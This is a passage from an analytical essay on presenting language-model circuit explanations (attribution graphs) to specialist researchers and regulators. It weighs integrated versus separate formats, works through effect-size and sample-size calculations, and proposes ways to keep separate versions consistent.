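In *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) made a more demanding comparison between removing worked-out steps on a fixed schedule and removing them according to each student's understanding. Their laboratory experiment and their classroom experiment both gave some evidence that students learned better with the adaptive schedule. The Chartered College of Teaching article describes a similar result for university students writing learning journals. Students whose prompts were gradually removed according to their progress did better than those who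 kept all the prompts.

These trials reasonably support adjusting help as people learn. However, they varied how much of a solution students saw, and none matched people to a diagram or to text. The tutors could also correct a wrong first guess about how much help a student needed at the next stage, whereas someone who reads an audit report once is given a format only once.

### Separate, optional or built-in text

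A company with readers of mixed expertise could write separate versions, let readers show or hide the explanatory text, or give everyone a diagram with the text on it.

Separate versions can leave out everything a particular reader doesn't need, but they depend on the screening. For circuits, a rapid test could ask people to judge statements such as these:

- Turning down the "Texas" box should make the answer "Austin" less likely. (True)
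- An error node marks a mistake in the model's answer. (False)
- Developers wrote a rule linking Dallas to Texas. (False)

The error-node statement tests notation literacy, while the one about developers tests knowledge of how language models work. A reader who misses only the first needs a key to the symbols, and one who misses only the second needs background on models, a difference that a single score would hide. The test would also need to be checked against a fuller assessment, because rapid tests have worked mostly in well-defined technical subjects. Kalyuga notes in *Managing Cognitive Load in Adaptive ICT-Based Learning* that their use in less well-defined subjects is still unproven.

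In Renkl and colleagues' second experiment, whenever one of the 41 students misjudged a statement, a program told the student to restudy either that one fact or the whole topic around it. Most students could fill the specific gap either way, but the broader prompt led to better learning overall. A reader who misunderstands error nodes may therefore need the whole key to the notation, since she may have misunderstood other symbols too.

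Expandable text can be used without first assessing readers' expertise, because readers choose for themselves what to open. But Kalyuga explains that they then have to decide when they need help and what kind, and beginners are the least able to do this. His earlier review describes the results of giving learners control as inconclusive, and more often negative than positive.

Some forms of learner control worked better. In a study of air traffic control training, people who chose tasks by preference learned about as much as people whose tasks were chosen by a computer, and both groups did better than people whose tasks were not adapted to them. In a small pilot study on dietetics, letting students choose from a computer's shortlist worked slightly better than letting the computer make the whole choice (an effect size of 0.25).

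The evidence on optional text for diagrams is indirect. The earlier experiments with glossaries and footnotes suggest that knowledgeable readers benefit when they can ignore explanations, while beginners do better with explanations in place. Showing the text when the page opens and letting readers close it would fit both findings. If the text starts out hidden, a regulator may never discover that she has misunderstood an arrow. Warnings about the limits of the evidence should always stay visible, because readers who haven't seen a warning can't know they need it.

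A single integrated version requires no screening or decisions, and nobody misses the text by accident, but it burdens readers who don't need the text. The Shakespeare experts who read notes between the lines couldn't help checking them against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the play. But a reviewer of a circuit explanation is supposed to compare its claims with what she knows, so the same habit could help her.

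A middle level of detail may also suit both experts and non-experts. Saharan, Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Fidelity in Didactic Visualization*, cite a study of biomedical images in which both groups preferred a middle level of abstraction. But the studies of AI explanations showed that people don't always understand the format they prefer best.

### When a second version is worth making

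The choice depends on how many readers are beginners, how much each format helps or harms them, and how accurate the screening is. Suppose that adding text to a diagram has the same effects as adding narration did in the nomogram study, 1.18 for novices and −0.62 for experts. If *p* is the share of novices, the average benefit of giving everyone the integrated format instead of the diagram alone is

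1.18*p* − 0.62(1 − *p*) = 1.80*p* − 0.62.

This is positive when *p* is more than 0.62/1.80, or about 34 percent. With fewer novices than that, the diagram alone is the better single format.

If half the readers are novices, giving everyone the integrated format gains 0.28 on average over the diagram alone. Matching the format to the reader with a screening test that is right 80 percent of the time for both groups increases the gain to 0.41. The novices it identifies correctly raise the average by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.18 = 0.47, and the experts who get the text by mistake lower it by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.06. The table repeats the calculation for other readerships.

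| Share of novices | Integrated for all | Matching, 80% accurate | Perfect matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.44 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| 30% | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

When screening is 80 percent accurate, matching is the best choice if novices make up between about 12 and 68 percent of readers. Outside that range, the losses from mistakes exceed the gains from matching, so one format for everyone is better. When half the readers are novices, screening must be at least 66 percent accurate for matching to beat the integrated format. The rapid verification test, at 76 percent accuracy, would meet that threshold, but the gain from matching would fall to about 0.37.

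Matching helps only modestly, even in the favourable case. The difference between 0.41 and 0.28 is about two and a half points on a test with a standard deviation of 20. A company would have to weigh this gain against the work of writing and checking a second version.

Whether matching is better also depends heavily on how much the text harms experts, which is less certain than how much it helps novices. If half the readers are novices and the screening is 80 percent accurate, matching beats the integrated format only if the text harms experts by more than about 0.30. The estimate of −0.62 came from 38 people, and its approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.27 to 0.03. If the true effect on experts were zero, the benefit of the text would shrink with expertise without reversing. The integrated format would then gain 0.59 and matching only 0.47, because screening errors would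 withhold the text from some novices even though giving it to everyone would harm no one.

These averages weight every reader equally. If a regulator who misunderstands the explanation could approve an unsafe model, while a researcher would only take longer to find what she needs, the novices' scores should count for more. Counting them double lowers the threshold for the integrated format from 34 to 21 percent.

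### Why the laboratory values don't carry over

The calculation shows how to make the decision, but nobody knows the right values for circuits. The harm to experts could be smaller than in the nomogram study, where narration set the pace, because readers of a circuit explanation can skip written text.

A trained apprentice could use the nomogram without any text, but even a specialist needs the labels on an attribution graph, so adding text could help her.

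The nomogram study also compared the same kind of people before and after training, whereas circuit researchers and regulators differ in much more than training. Each effect size uses its own group's standard deviation, so averaging the two makes sense only if scores vary about equally in both groups. Regulators' scores might vary much more than circuit researchers' scores.

The calculation compares only a diagram with and without text. Prose without a diagram may be the best choice for an overseer, but the nomogram figures don't cover that option.

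### An experiment on circuit explanations

An experiment that supplied the missing values would recruit specialist readers and oversight readers, and give both groups the same circuits in three formats:

- **Diagram only:** a supernode graph with a short name on each box and a key to the symbols.
- **Integrated:** the same graph with explanations and test results on the boxes.
- **Prose only:** an account written to make sense without a diagram.

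Without the short names, the comparison would be unfair to the diagram. Even with them, the diagram-only version would lack some information the other two contain. To test the effect of format separately from content, the researchers could list every fact the explanation should convey and put the missing test results in a small table beside the diagram.

The researchers would also have to avoid changing several visual features at once. Saharan and colleagues describe this as a common fault in research on teaching images, where a "more realistic" picture may also have different colours, labels and context, so nobody can tell which difference affected learning. The graphs in the diagram-only and integrated versions should therefore have the same boxes, arrows, colours and layout. Someone other than the researchers should check that a well-informed reader could answer every test question from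 any version.

Before reading, participants would take separate tests of notation literacy and knowledge of language models. The analysis should use the actual scores instead of splitting participants at the median. It could then show whether a machine-learning engineer who has never seen an attribution graph does better with the format that suits researchers or the one that suits regulators.

The tasks should resemble the readers' work. Participants could trace a path through the circuit, predict the effect of weakening one component, look for flaws in the explanation, and decide whether the evidence supports a claim about the model, with "can't tell" as one of the answers.

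For this last task, the researchers would insert an error into half of the explanations. A group of features might be labeled protective even though the test results show more harmful answers when the group is stronger. Or the conclusion might be that the model always works this way, when the evidence covers only one prompt. Every format has to include the evidence needed to detect the error. Leaving out a shortcut would be a fair test only if the reader also had a result that the remaining path couldn't explain.

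The other half of the explanations would be sound. Otherwise, someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Tithi and colleagues' tutor always showed how many errors remained, which makes sense for teaching, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether there are any. The score should reward finding real flaws and penalise false alarms. The researchers should also record reading times, since a format that helps people find slightly more flaws may take twice as long to read.

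The prose-only group would help decide between the explanations of the effect. If overseers do poorly with the bare diagram but equally well with prose alone and with the integrated format, the diagram probably adds little for them. If they do best with prose alone, unfamiliar notation may be hindering them even when the diagram includes text.

### How many people it would take

The main question is whether the effect of the format differs between the two readerships, and δ is the size of that difference. In the nomogram study, δ was 1.18 − (−0.62) = 1.80, but smaller values are more likely for people who can read at their own pace.

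Take the simplest comparison, with two readerships, two formats and one format per person. If each of the four groups has *n* people, chance gives each group's average a variance of 1/*n*, measured in standard deviations. The estimate of δ combines four averages, so its standard error is 2/√*n*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, known as 80 percent power, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Therefore

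*n* = (2.8 × 2/δ)² ≈ 31.4/δ².

| What the researchers want to detect | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The format effect differs by δ = 1 | 32 | 128 |
| The format effect differs by δ = 0.5 | 126 | 504 |
| The text harms specialists by *d* = 0.4 | 98 | 196 specialists |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. Adding the prose-only groups raises the totals in the top two rows to 192 and 756. These totals don't allow for multiple comparisons.

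The last row is necessary because δ can also be significant when the integrated version's advantage only narrows for specialists, in which case everyone could use that version. Showing that specialists need a different version requires evidence that the text harms them.

Finding 196 specialists would be difficult. Attribution graphs are new, and the people who read them professionally probably work in a few companies, universities and research groups. Recruiting extra overseers would help only a little, because with δ = 0.5 the study would still need at least 63 specialists for each format, however many overseers took part.

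Repeated measures would help more. If each specialist reads some circuits in one format and some in the other, the researchers can compare each person's scores across formats, which removes the differences between good and poor readers. If scores in the two formats have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a harm of 0.4 takes about 49 specialists in total instead of 196. With a correlation of 0.7, about 30 would be enough. Testing each person on several circuits per format makes the scores more reliable, which should raise the correlation.

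But people learn as they go. In the flowchart experiment, untrained students got much more from the diagrams after they had read the text, and an overseer who starts with an integrated graph may then be able to read the next one without help. The researchers should vary the order, use a new circuit each time, and separately analyse the first circuit each person reads, since that reading is closest to real use by an overseer who sees one explanation a year.

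Extra readings also can't make up for a narrow choice of circuits. If 49 people all read the same four circuits, the results might depend on something peculiar to those four. The knowledge-map experiment found a benefit on one topic and none on another, so this is a serious risk.

Another way around the shortage would be to teach a randomly chosen group of machine-learning students to read attribution graphs and leave the rest untrained. This would show whether learning the notation changes which format works best. Comparing researchers with regulators can't show that, because the two groups differ in many other ways. People with years of experience might still respond differently from newly trained students.

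### Keeping separate versions consistent

Even if matching improved everyone's score, separate versions could come to differ in content. A writer might shorten the overseers' version by removing the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, or a researcher might correct a label in the graph but not in the prose. A company would also have an incentive to put an awkward test result only in the version that regulators don't read. A regulator and a researcher could then disagree about a model without realising that they had seen different evidence.

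One safeguard is to write both versions from a single record of claims. For the Dallas circuit, one entry might state that the model represents Texas on the way to its answer. The entry would also list the features involved, the result of replacing Texas with California, and the prompts the researchers tested. Each sentence in the prose and each box in the graph would refer to an entry. Anyone who corrected the record would then have to update both versions, which would carry the same date and version number.

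The versions could differ in wording and detail, but they should contain the same warnings and reach the same conclusions with the same confidence. The overseer should also be able to open the specialist version, or ask an independent specialist to read it for her. Even if she never does, the company would know that someone could compare the two.

A practical check is to write questions about the circuit and have one person answer them from the prose and another from the graph. The questions might cover whether the model has another route to the answer, how many prompts the researchers tested, and what remains unexplained. If two competent readers give different answers, the prose and the graph differ in content, or one of them is unclear.

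Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on circuit explanations, and they add to the work of producing a second version. Collapsible text reduces the problem, since the underlying document is the same for everyone. But a regulator who leaves a section closed has in effect read a different document, so the writer has to make sure that the visible text is accurate without the hidden part.
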